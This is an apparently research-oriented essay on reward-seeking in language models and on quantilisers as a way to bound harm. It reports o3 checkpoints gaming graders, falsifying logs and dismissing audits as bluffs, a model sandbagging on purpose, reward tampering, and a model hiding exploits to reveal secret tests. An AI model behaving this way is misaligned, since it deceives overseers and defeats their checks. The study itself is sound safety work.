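These results come from one training run of one model, and mostly from short tasks. Training on invented documents can also fail to teach a model the intended belief. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post by the same team, describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that a very high test score would lead developers to erase some of its abilities. The model sometimes concluded that they had already done so, and did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer clever enough to do well. If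 a model shows no gap, the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

### A hint in the prompt

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment. A user gives an instruction about which number to produce, and a separate field in the same prompt hints that an odd number will earn reward, so following the hint means disobeying the user. The researchers compared an early o3 checkpoint, a late one and the o3 that OpenAI released.

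The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two, however the researchers worded the instruction. It did not follow the hint when they renamed the reward field "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying whatever number stood out. It could also decode a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, using only its chain of thought, and then follow it.

The researchers also told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want it to, but the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. Warning it that they would almost certainly audit the answer did not stop this either. When the prompt said that a person would read its reasoning after any violation, the model sometimes concluded that this was a bluff because there would be too much data for anyone to check.

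*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a similar test. A user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and a checkpoint from late in training answered 4.

Such prompts are weaker evidence than planted beliefs, because a model that reads about a reward may not believe that the reward exists. It may be guessing which of two conflicting instructions the prompt's writer meant. The write-up of the toy environment acknowledges this, and says that the environment measures which interpretation the model leans towards and how that changes during training.

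### Goal, means or habit

Even a model that clearly acts on its beliefs about a grader may do so for different reasons. Researchers call it a terminal reward-seeker if it seeks approval for its own sake, and an instrumental one if it seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The difference matters most when the grader loses its power, because an instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to keep pleasing it.

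The *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* post considers current reward-seeking more likely to be terminal than instrumental, but says that all the results from planted beliefs fit both explanations. It proposes planting a different belief, about whether graders can affect what the model could achieve later, because only an instrumental reward-seeker should respond to it.

In the discussion beneath *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argues that a model with a hidden long-term plan would not take such obvious bait, because it would reveal its misalignment and invite retraining. One of the researchers replies that o3 had not yet had any training that penalised looking misaligned, and that developers rarely respond to such small offences with heavy retraining. The researcher thinks nobody can currently tell which kind of reward-seeker the model was,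 because its reasoning about what the testers wanted was so tangled that it could support almost any reading. The researcher also doubts that this model could pursue a secret goal coherently over a long period.

A third possibility is that models mention graders mostly out of habit, because a coding task may remind them of the exams and marking schemes in their pretraining text. Pretraining probably supplies the ideas, but it cannot explain why o3 used them more and more during reinforcement learning. A fixed habit also cannot explain the grader gap, because a model that always writes double quotes would do so whatever it believed about the grader.

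This behaviour may still depend on the situation. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task, and they chose coding because developers train models heavily on it. Metagaming seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These figures cover only what the models wrote down, and they come from models other than the o3 checkpoints.

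The results also bear on Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a reward optimiser. A model that answers 4 when someone asks for an odd number has put reward ahead of its task in that instance. But on prompts that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in only 39% to 42% of runs. Reinforcement learning seems to have moved o3 towards the reward optimiser that Turner doubted it would produce, without making o3 seek reward consistently.

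### Does safety training remove it or hide it?

The effects of safety training after the capabilities stage varied widely by environment. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the knowledge test that gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

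Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the large fall in Log Falsification happened because the model learned to behave well for good reasons or because it learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that models can have such thoughts without writing them down. A monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the chain of thought mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed a similar internal representation in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

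The released o3 followed the hint in the toy environment less often than the late checkpoint did, which raises the same question. The commenter who doubted that the model had a hidden plan thinks safety training mostly worked for the right reasons, since OpenAI probably did not train on prompts like these. The researcher replies that o3 partly learned to recognise traps, and that it still hacks rewards in real use. They agree that training reduced the behaviour but disagree about how much of the underlying motive is left.

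The motive may also persist because training cannot give a model more reward for caring less about reward. If the model already tries to please its grader, safety training may teach it only that graders want honesty in certain situations. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, adding harmlessness training did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model to stop flattering users cut the rate substantially, but the model still tampered more than one that had never been through the series of tasks.

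Doing the safety training first does not solve the problem either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught the smaller model gpt-oss-20b a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Without the constitution, the same training raised the model's hacking rate on one set of impossible tasks from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the constitution also learned to hack, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks. Some of the earlier training survived, since these models still hacked less than the original gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks very unlike the coding environments.

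### How much of the inference has appeared

In Cohen and colleagues' argument, an agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, tests them, and then takes control of the source. Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in trained models.

Models form hypotheses about how they are graded and look for evidence. In Log Falsification, o3 speculated that another language model might score its answer for believability, or that the scoring might depend on certain keywords. In some tests, o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or opened its code in up to a third of runs. Højmark and colleagues cite a more active case from METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, which is the closest any of these models came to the robot that covers its lens to see what happens.

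None of these studies followed a model as it revised its beliefs from one reward to the next. Researchers planted the belief about the grader in some experiments, and the prompt supplied it in the toy environment. The studies therefore show what models do once they have such a belief, but not whether a model would work out from experience that its reward depends on the camera rather than the office. The link from belief to action has the strongest support, because when the researchers changed the belief, the behaviour changed too.

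There is much less evidence of tampering. A model that changes its quotation marks or breaks a promise to a supervisor is trying to get a better grade without altering the grader. Redwood's models did tamper, since they edited the files that determined their reward, but their training rewarded this directly, so they did not have to infer anything. Anthropic's 45 cases are the only ones here in which a model rewrote its reward without having been rewarded for doing so. No model in these experiments tried to secure lasting control of its reward or to keep people away from it.

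The comparisons described here varied the amount of training but not the strength of regularisation, so they cannot show whether a stronger KL penalty would have made o3 reason less about its grader. The smaller effect at the early checkpoint fits Byrnes's suggestion that longer training ties an agent's desires more closely to its reward, but this result comes from a single run, and the early checkpoint was also less capable.

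Khursheed and colleagues came closest to testing regularisation when they kept rewarding models for following their constitution while other rewards pushed them to break it. This made the models slower to learn to answer harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, but they still answered 65% of them by the end. It did not reduce their hacking on coding tasks.

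## Quantilisers: bounding harm by choosing at random among good actions

Developers cannot always tell what a model believes about its grader, so a limit on harm is most useful if it holds whatever the model has inferred. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed an agent with such a limit, called a quantiliser. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the actions that a base policy might take. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, describes a quantiliser based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry on a discussion forum, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

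### The rule and its guarantee

A designer can approximate a quantiliser with q = 1% as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 actions from the base policy.
2. Rank them by expected proxy reward.
3. Pick one of the top ten at random and carry it out.

The exact rule ranks every possible action and lists actions from the top down until their total probability under the base policy is q. It then samples from the list in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. If the last action would take the total past q, the rule counts only the part of its probability that fits.

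Suppose human cleaners supply the base policy for the office-cleaning robot, and the robot already believes the camera hypothesis. The probabilities for one shift might then look like this:

| Action | Proxy score | Base policy | Quantiliser, q = 1% | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape the lens | 100 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Clean every corner | 95 | 0.4% | 40% | 0% |
| Clean carefully | 85 | 5% | 59.99% | 0% |
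| Clean as usual | 70 | 94.5999% | 0% | 0% |

The quantiliser cleans much better than the people it learned from. It also tapes the lens a hundred times as often, but still only once in 10,000 shifts.

The guarantee rests on this factor of a hundred. Write β(a) for the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser. Discarding all but a fraction q of the base policy's behaviour multiplies the probability of what remains by 1/q, so for every action

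Q(a) ≤ β(a)/q.

Now give each action a cost c(a), which can be any number from zero upwards. The quantiliser's expected cost is then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ β(a) c(a),

or at most 1/q times the base policy's expected cost. Nothing in this derivation depends on how the agent ranks its actions, so the bound is the same whether the robot believes the office hypothesis or the camera hypothesis. The designers do not need to know the cost function either.

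The three-step approximation has the same bound. The robot has at most a one-in-ten chance of carrying out each of the 1,000 draws, so the expected harm is at most 1,000 × 1/10, or 100, times that of a single draw. A comment beneath the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests that it is simpler and almost as good to draw N actions and take the best. By the same reasoning, the expected harm from this method is at most N times the base policy's.

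The bound doesn't help if the base policy causes harm with probability close to q. If the cleaners taped the lens in 1% of shifts, and taping always scored highest, a 1% quantiliser would tape it in every shift.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the quantiliser is the best rule for designers who know only that the cost function is never negative, and who want the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times the base policy's for every such function. A rule that takes some action a with probability greater than β(a)/q fails this requirement. If the cost is 1/β(a) for that action and zero for every other, the base policy's expected cost is exactly 1, but the rule's is more than 1/q.

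Every acceptable rule must therefore keep each action's probability at or below β(a)/q. A quantiliser earns as much proxy reward as possible under these limits by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the second best, and so on until it has used up all the probability.

The proof also shows why the agent chooses at random. A seemingly moderate rule of always taking the action at the 95th percentile would give that action a probability of 100%, so the agent would do harm every time if the action were harmful.

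Another suggestion is to skip the very top of the ranking and sample from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. This would stop the robot in the table from taping its lens. But if the designers know nothing about how harmful the actions are, they have no reason to think the top is worse than the part just below it, and skipping it only loses proxy reward. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* expects that the lower band would usually contain bad actions too.

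### Repeated decisions

Taylor's bound applies to one decision, and small risks accumulate. If the base policy tampers once in a million decisions, a 1% quantiliser may tamper once in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance of at least one act of tampering is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The base policy's chance over the same period is about 1%. If someone removes the tape the morning after the robot tampers, the expected damage is one bad shift in 10,000. But if one success gives the robot lasting control of its reward, as in Cohen's argument, the harm continues after that shift. Keeping the chance of at least one success over the whole period to 10% would take a q of about 9.5%, which leaves the robot much less room to improve on the cleaners.

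Designers could instead quantilise whole plans. The robot would draw complete plans for all 10,000 decisions from the base policy, rank them by total reward, and follow one from the top 1%. This does not necessarily make tampering less likely. About 1% of the base policy's plans include some tampering, and if one act lifts a plan above every honest one, these plans fill nearly all of the top 1%. The robot would then tamper with about 99.5% probability. Both methods allow an expected total of one act of tampering.

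Quantilising whole plans, rather than each step separately, limits harm from combinations of steps. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum, and the base policy picks both at random. If the agent quantilises each choice separately with q = 1/8, both numbers will be above 0.875, which happens once in 64 tries under the base policy. If it quantilises the pair, it picks at random among pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than eight times as likely as before. For a harm that occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, the first method multiplies the risk by 64 and the second by eight. If the agent quantilises n choices separately, the risk can grow by a factor of up to (1/q)^n.

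In this way, steps that are each likely can add up to a very unlikely plan. In a more extreme example, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy is to choose by tossing a coin. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades form the code of a dangerous AI, each trade is still at most twice as likely as under the base policy, but the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

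Quantilising each step is safe enough if the total cost is the sum of the costs of the steps, because the factor of 1/q then applies to the total as well. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post from 2018, extends this case to problems in which each action affects the agent's next situation. The unknown cost becomes an unknown penalty at each step. Kosoy gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time, and concludes that quantilising is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. But the assumption that costs add up excludes cases like the trading program, and designers who don't know the cost function may not know whether the assumption holds.

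### When quantilising beats copying and maximising

Low harm does not guarantee a good result. An agent that copied the base policy would have an even lower bound on its harm than a quantiliser, and a maximiser would earn more proxy reward. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out which of the three agents guarantees the most true reward.

Carey splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the designers left out. For instance, when the robot tapes its lens, the hidden part is negative because the proxy reward is too high. Human demonstrations serve as the base policy, and Carey assumes that their average hidden loss is at most k. The reasoning is that teachers may forget to state a rule but usually follow it when they demonstrate the task.

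If the hidden part is never positive, so that the proxy may overstate the true reward but never understates it, a quantiliser guarantees an average true reward of at least

average proxy reward of the top fraction q − k/q.

Suppose the demonstrations have an average proxy reward of 0.60 and an average hidden loss of at most 0.001. The average proxy reward is 0.80 for the top 10% of demonstrations, 0.90 for the top 1% and 0.95 for the top 0.1%. Copying all of them guarantees a true reward of at least 0.599. Quantilising guarantees 0.79 with q = 10% and 0.80 with q = 1%. With q = 0.1% the guarantee falls to −0.05, because the possible hidden loss is a thousand times as large as with copying. Quantilising at 1% therefore gives the best guarantee of these options. If the proxy reward rose more slowly towards the top, copying might be best.

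The guarantee is weaker if the proxy can also understate the true reward. If the hidden part can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With q = 1%, this is 99c, so an unrecorded benefit of 0.01 points could lower the guarantee by 0.99 points.

This happens because hidden benefits can conceal hidden harms. Suppose the cleaners sometimes cause a flood and sometimes notice a fire in time, and the camera records neither. The harm and benefit may cancel out on average, so the demonstrations look harmless. But a quantiliser selects for tidy pictures, so it might keep the behaviour that causes floods and drop the behaviour that prevents fires. MIRI's announcement mentions the same weakness: quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

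Carey proves that only exact copying guarantees anything if the hidden part has no upper or lower limit. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either copying or maximising, not from any quantiliser in between.

Tampering seems to fit Carey's first case, since it raises the proxy too high. But the condition must also hold for honest actions, and a camera that misses part of the office will miss some of the cleaning.

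### Carey's three tests

Carey then tested quantilisers in three simple environments with deliberately flawed proxies. In the first, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line quickly, but its proxy reward measured how far to the right it was. In the second, a simulated hopping robot's true reward depended on staying upright and moving forward, but its proxy measured how far it leaned forward. The third was a video pinball game in which a player can score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The proxy was the game's score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for time spent on this trick.

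People supplied 901 recordings of the car task, 3,835 of the hopping robot task and 380 of pinball. For each quantiliser, Carey trained a network to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy reward. Carey compared the quantilisers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with an agent that used reinforcement learning to maximise the proxy.

The maximisers earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilisers earned more true reward than the maximisers every time, although the theory guaranteed nothing for the car or the hopping robot.

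A quantiliser with q = 1% did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but larger values of q brought little improvement. On the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory suggested the reverse, because pinball was the only task in which the hidden part could never be positive. Carey points out that the quantilisers saw only a sample of the base policy and learned to imitate it imperfectly. The small samples may have mattered, since the top 1% of the pinball recordings is only about four games.

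These results support quantilising over maximising a bad proxy, but they give little reason to prefer quantilising to imitation. They concern reward hacking in small games in which no agent could alter how its reward was calculated or had to work out where the reward came from.

### Setting q from the proxy's error

Under Taylor's rule, the designers choose q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. In 2023 Jeremy Gillen proposed calculating q from evidence of the proxy's accuracy.

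The example with a hidden loss of 0.001 shows a simple version. If the designers know how far the proxy is from the true reward on average under the base policy, they can compare the guarantees for different values of q and pick the value with the highest guarantee. If even that guarantee is worse than doing nothing, the agent should do nothing.

Gillen replaces the single figure for error with a probability distribution. For each policy, the agent assigns a probability to each possible true reward. The designers check these estimates against labelled examples of ordinary behaviour kept out of training. This gives them an upper limit on the average error, called a generalisation bound.

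Gillen then treats the error as the harm to be limited, adding a constant so that it is never negative. If the agent makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, the average of this shifted error can grow by at most a factor of 1/q. For each way of choosing policies, the agent considers the worst true reward function that fits this larger limit, and it adopts the way whose worst case is best. Better evidence about the proxy allows the agent to optimise harder.

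In Gillen's toy examples, the result is often a quantiliser, but sometimes it also avoids the highest-ranked policies because their estimates are too uncertain. This uncertainty gives designers a reason to exclude those policies, which they lacked in Taylor's original problem. The examples use an artificial distribution and an invented error limit, so they illustrate the calculation but don't show that it works for a real model.

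If the agent might tamper, people would have to label the examples by inspecting the office themselves, and the robot must not be able to influence their reports. If the labels came from the robot's camera, the test would only measure how well the agent predicts the camera's score, and the error could be close to zero even if the office were dirty.

The *AISC team report* (2023), from a follow-up project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that an agent with ideal beliefs about the possible errors in its proxy does not need soft optimisation. Such an agent would discount suspiciously high scores and could then safely maximise the adjusted scores.

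In one of the team's examples, safe actions have accurate proxy values, while those of unsafe actions are mostly noise. The highest proxy values come from unsafe actions, so the true reward falls as the proxy rises towards its maximum. An agent that can tell the two kinds of action apart avoids this problem, but one with mistaken beliefs about them still runs into it. The team considered soft optimisation as a response to such mistakes, but had not yet tested whether it does better than maximising with flawed beliefs.

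### Is a quantiliser just an optimiser with a short output?

A critic argued in 2021 that quantilisers add nothing to the older idea of restricting what an AI can output. If q is 2^−n, a quantiliser performs about as well as a perfect optimiser limited to n bits of output, give or take a fixed number of bits.

The argument assumes that the base policy writes strategies at random, so a strategy that takes n bits to write down has a probability of roughly 2^−n. The best such strategy is therefore common enough that everything in the quantiliser's top fraction is about as good or better. Conversely, the optimiser can search a fixed list of random strategies until it finds one in the top 2^−n. It should need to check about 2^n of them, and identifying its choice takes about n bits. Researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and were generally dissatisfied with the idea, so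 the critic regarded quantilisers as a failure.

The main reply is that a quantiliser is only as safe or as clever as its base policy. A humanoid robot that moves at random will almost always twitch on the floor. A quantiliser with this base policy needs a tiny q to make coffee, and a q that small gives it enough optimising power to do many other things. If the base policy is instead people controlling the robot with a joystick, who succeed in making coffee half the time, a quantiliser with q = 25% can improve on them. It is comparable to an optimiser that uses two bits of output to pick the best of four human attempts. A q of 1% corresponds to about 6.6 bits.

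The equivalence is therefore a good argument against using a tiny q with an uninformative base policy. It is weaker when people already do the task fairly well, but then the quantiliser cannot go far beyond them, and small gains take a lot of computing power. In the 2022 forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn notes that the obvious method needs about 1/q samples for each action, so 20 bits of optimisation take about a million samples. Jermyn suspects that developers would do better to use the computing power for a larger model. A commenter replies that they could avoid repeating the sampling for every action by training a second model to imitate the selected actions.

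### Modest goals and drastic plans

Another objection is that an agent can come into conflict with people even if its goal is not extreme. An AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips might expect people to shut it down, and stopping them might be the surest way to get its paperclips. Similarly, a robot that wants only a good score for today's shift has a reason to keep people away from its camera.

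Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that such tendencies are not limited to maximisers. In their Pac-Man example, dying at once leads to one possible ending and surviving leads to two. If an agent prefers to die under some set of values for the three endings, swapping the value of death with that of either other ending makes it prefer to survive. Most ways of assigning the values therefore favour survival. The result holds for any decision rule that changes its choice in this way when the values are swapped. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes among these rules quantilisers whose base policy gives every option the same probability.

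That assumption matters because if most options involve gaining power, a policy that treats all options equally will often gain power. But human cleaners almost never try to take over a building, and a quantiliser based on them can do so at most 1/q times as often, even if its goal gives it a reason to seek power.

MIRI's announcement gives a similar answer to the worry that a quantiliser might build a maximiser to do its work. If the base policy would rarely delegate to a maximiser, the quantiliser will rarely do so either. This answer is less convincing when the base policy imitates programmers, who run optimisation programs all the time.

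*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a later design that relies less on chance. The designers set an acceptable range for the expected results on several measures at once, and the agent uses separate performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of reaching that range. This may be better than sampling if many of the plans that reach the goal are unsafe. However, the designers must then specify what makes a plan safe, which a quantiliser leaves to the base policy.

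### When the base policy already understands its reward

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The chosen apple is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has checked it. But quantilising requires a distribution of actions in which harmful ones are rare, and where to get such a trusted distribution remains an open question.

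Today the obvious source is a language model. Jermyn suggests prompting a model trained on human text to describe how a good and capable person would do the task. Carey points out in a short note that a prompted model can itself count as a quantiliser, with q equal to the probability that a person would write that prompt. Most prompts are very improbable, so the guarantee relative to ordinary human writing is very weak. Selecting the best of the model's answers weakens it further. Jermyn also worries that a small q makes the answer more likely to come from something unlike a person, such as the model's imitation of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

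A model trained with reinforcement learning may also have learned how its reward arises. The bound still holds, but the base policy's rate of tampering may be much higher than one in a million. The model in Anthropic's 2024 experiment rewrote its reward code in about 0.14% of trials. A quantiliser with q = 1% and this model as its base policy could tamper in up to about 14% of similar trials. With q below 0.14%, it could tamper every time. If the reward it uses to rank actions includes the gains from tampering, it will select the actions that tamper.

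Observing no tampering in a finite number of trials gives only a loose limit on how often a quantiliser might tamper. Anthropic's comparison model, which had only learned to be helpful, never tampered in 100,000 trials, so we can be 95% confident that its rate was below about one in 33,000. The resulting limit for a 1% quantiliser is about one in 330. Confirming a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million trials without tampering.

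Repeated training can also gradually remove the protection. A commenter on Jermyn's post suggests feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that the standard of its answers gradually rises. Suppose developers did this with a 1% quantiliser and used each new model as the next base policy. Each round could multiply the rate of tampering by 100, so an act that began at one in a million could become certain after three rounds. The commenter does not know whether this method would be safer. Jermyn replies that one might hope gradual improvement would keep the model similar to a person, but thinks it could still produce a dangerous model.

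The rate can also change without further training, because it depends on what the model believes. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 9% of runs under one belief about its grader and in 87% under the opposite belief. A quantiliser with q = 10% could raise these rates to 90% and 100%. Its bound is a multiple of the base policy's rate in the current situation, so a low rate in tests gives no protection if the model behaves differently once it believes that nobody is checking.

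## Quantilisation when some states report false rewards

Taylor's bound limits how much more harm a quantiliser does than its base policy, but does not guarantee how much true reward the agent earns. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied how much true reward agents can earn when their reward signal is false in some situations. They modelled the problem mathematically, proved how well several kinds of agent can do, and ran a small experiment.

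### True and observed reward

One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reward. In the model, the robot is always in one of a finite number of states, such as standing in the shower or standing in a clean kitchen, and its actions move it between them. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns the true reward into the number that the robot receives:

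observed reward in s = C_s(R(s)).

The corruption function leaves the reward unchanged in the kitchen but turns every true reward into 1 in the shower, so the shower is a corrupt state. The model also covers wireheading, where the corrupt states are those in which the agent has hijacked its reward channel. In another example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

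This kind of corruption is harder to handle than random noise. If a sensor made random errors, the robot could visit each state many times and average the rewards, but the shower gives a reward of 1 on every visit. A similar distinction matters when developers train language models with programs that check answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a checker's error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites experiments in which random error rates of up to 15% did little damage to training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that systematic errors can delay training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on their type.

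Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knows the environment from the start. They average this over a very long run, so a regret of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Because the agent does not know which environment it is in, they look at its regret in the worst environment it might face.

### No agent succeeds without assumptions

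If any pattern of true rewards and any corruption function are possible, no agent can do well in every environment. The robot might suspect that the reward from the shower is false and bake cakes instead. But the reward from baking could equally be the false one, and the robot cannot determine which is false from anything it observes.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. A true reward of r in the original becomes 1 − r in the mirror image, and the corruption function changes so that every observed reward stays the same. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. If its average true reward is g in the original, it is 1 − g in the mirror image.

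Let M be the highest average true reward any policy can earn in the original environment, and m the lowest. The agent's regret in the original is M − g. The best policy in the mirror image earns 1 − m, so the agent's regret in the mirror image is (1 − m) − (1 − g), or g − m. The two regrets sum to M − m, the regret of the worst possible policy, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. If M is 1 and m is 0, every agent has regret of at least 0.5 per step in one of the two environments.

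Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the two are related.

### Wanting the true reward is not enough

Their main assumption is that only a limited number of states are corrupt. The designers may also know that certain states are safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory. The shower, the boat race and wireheading all violate the perhaps more natural assumption that every observed reward is close to the true one.

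Everitt and colleagues also assume an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state it likes. High true rewards are also common. For any x between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − x of the states have a true reward of x or more, so at least half have 0.5 or more and at least a tenth have 0.9 or more. They acknowledge that agents outside toy problems usually can't stay wherever they like.

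Even in such an environment, an agent that maximises observed reward may settle in the shower. So may an agent that wants the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence about it. Suppose there are ten states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The agent visits them all, assumes that each observed reward is more likely to be true than false, and settles in the state with an observed reward of 1.0. But two states are corrupt. The one it chose has a true reward of 0.1, and the one with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0. The agent gets 0.9 less per step than it could, and never finds out. With a hundred states arranged the same way, it would get 0.99 less.

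An agent with different initial beliefs could settle in another state. But as long as its beliefs favour one state over all the others, its favourite state could be among the worst in an environment that looks the same to the agent. The agent cannot check for this, because it learns about a state's reward only while in that state. The same paper considers agents that can learn about a state from elsewhere, which changes the feedback instead of softening the optimisation.

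This agent has no incentive to seek false reward, and would leave the shower if it knew the reward there was false. Removing the incentive to tamper therefore doesn't guarantee a good result if the agent can't tell which rewards are false.

### Sampling among high-reward states

The quantiliser in this model explores until it has visited every state. It then picks uniformly at random from the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold τ, goes there and stays. Taylor's quantiliser instead samples from a trusted base policy.

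With a threshold of 0.55, the quantiliser in the ten-state example would choose among the states that report 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The state that reports 1.0 has a true reward of 0.1, so the average true reward is 0.62. The quantiliser's regret is 0.38, compared with 0.9 for the agent that settled in the state with the highest observed reward.

The general guarantee depends on f, the fraction of states that are corrupt:

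1. At least a fraction 1 − τ of all states have a true reward of τ or more, because high rewards are common.
2. Corrupt states with a lower true reward can also get onto the list, but they make up at most a fraction f of all states. The chance of picking one is therefore at most f/(1 − τ). Corruption can keep good states off the list too, but each corrupt state used for this is one fewer false entry, so the limit still holds.
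3. If the agent picks any other state, it earns at least τ per step. Its average true reward is therefore at least τ(1 − f/(1 − τ)).
4. This guarantee is highest when τ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². No agent can earn more than 1, so the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √f)².

The second step reuses Taylor's bound, with a uniform distribution over states as the base policy and 1 − τ in place of q. The guarantee on true reward is possible because this model assumes that non-corrupt states report their true rewards exactly.

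Suppose 0.1% of states are corrupt, such as ten in a world of 10,000. The best threshold is about 0.968, and at least 316 states have a true reward that high. The chance of picking a falsely listed state is at most about 3.2%, so the quantilising agent earns an average true reward of at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. Its regret is therefore at most about 0.06, whereas the two maximising agents can have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions.

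The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common:

| Corrupt states | Best threshold | Highest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When corruption is rare, the limit is roughly 2√f, so designers must make corrupt states about four times rarer to halve it. They also need a good estimate of f to set the threshold. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, a threshold of 0.99 lowers the guaranteed true reward to about 0.89, and a threshold of 0.999 lowers it to zero.

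A regret of 0.06 is an average over the agent's random choice. The agent chooses a state once and stays there, so it may have a 3% chance of ending up in a corrupt state permanently.

Randomness helps here only because the corrupt states may be exactly those that a maximiser prefers, as in the shower and boat race examples. Everitt and colleagues note that sampling would achieve nothing if corruption affected states at random. They compare sampling to shuffling the input to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is usually fast but very slow on certain inputs. With shuffling, no particular input is reliably slow.

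### When the agent has to keep moving

Most agents earn reward by moving between states. A simple extension would be to sample among policies with a high observed reward, but many of these may get their reward from the same corrupt state. For example, there may be thousands of ways to walk to the shower and back, and choosing among them at random gives no protection.

Everitt and colleagues therefore track where each policy gets its reward. A state's contribution to a policy is the share of time the policy spends there multiplied by the state's observed reward. Suppose a policy loops through four states, spending equal time in each, and two of them report a reward of 1 while the others report 0. The two states that report 1 contribute 0.25 each, and together they support the policy at a threshold of 0.5.

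The general quantiliser finds separate groups of states that each support a policy at the chosen threshold. It picks a state at random from all the groups and follows the policy that the state's group supports. A policy that draws on many states is more likely to be chosen, and it would take very bad luck for all of those states to be corrupt. If the groups contain n states in total and k states are corrupt, the agent's regret is at most

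1 − τ(1 − k/n).

This limit has the same form as before, but the threshold usually has to be much lower. In the loop, the threshold can be at most 0.5, so the limit on regret is at least 0.5 even with no corruption. Part of the reason is that the formula measures regret against an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step, which may be impossible for any agent that has to travel. If the agent spends most of its time travelling, the threshold falls towards zero and the limit rises towards 1.

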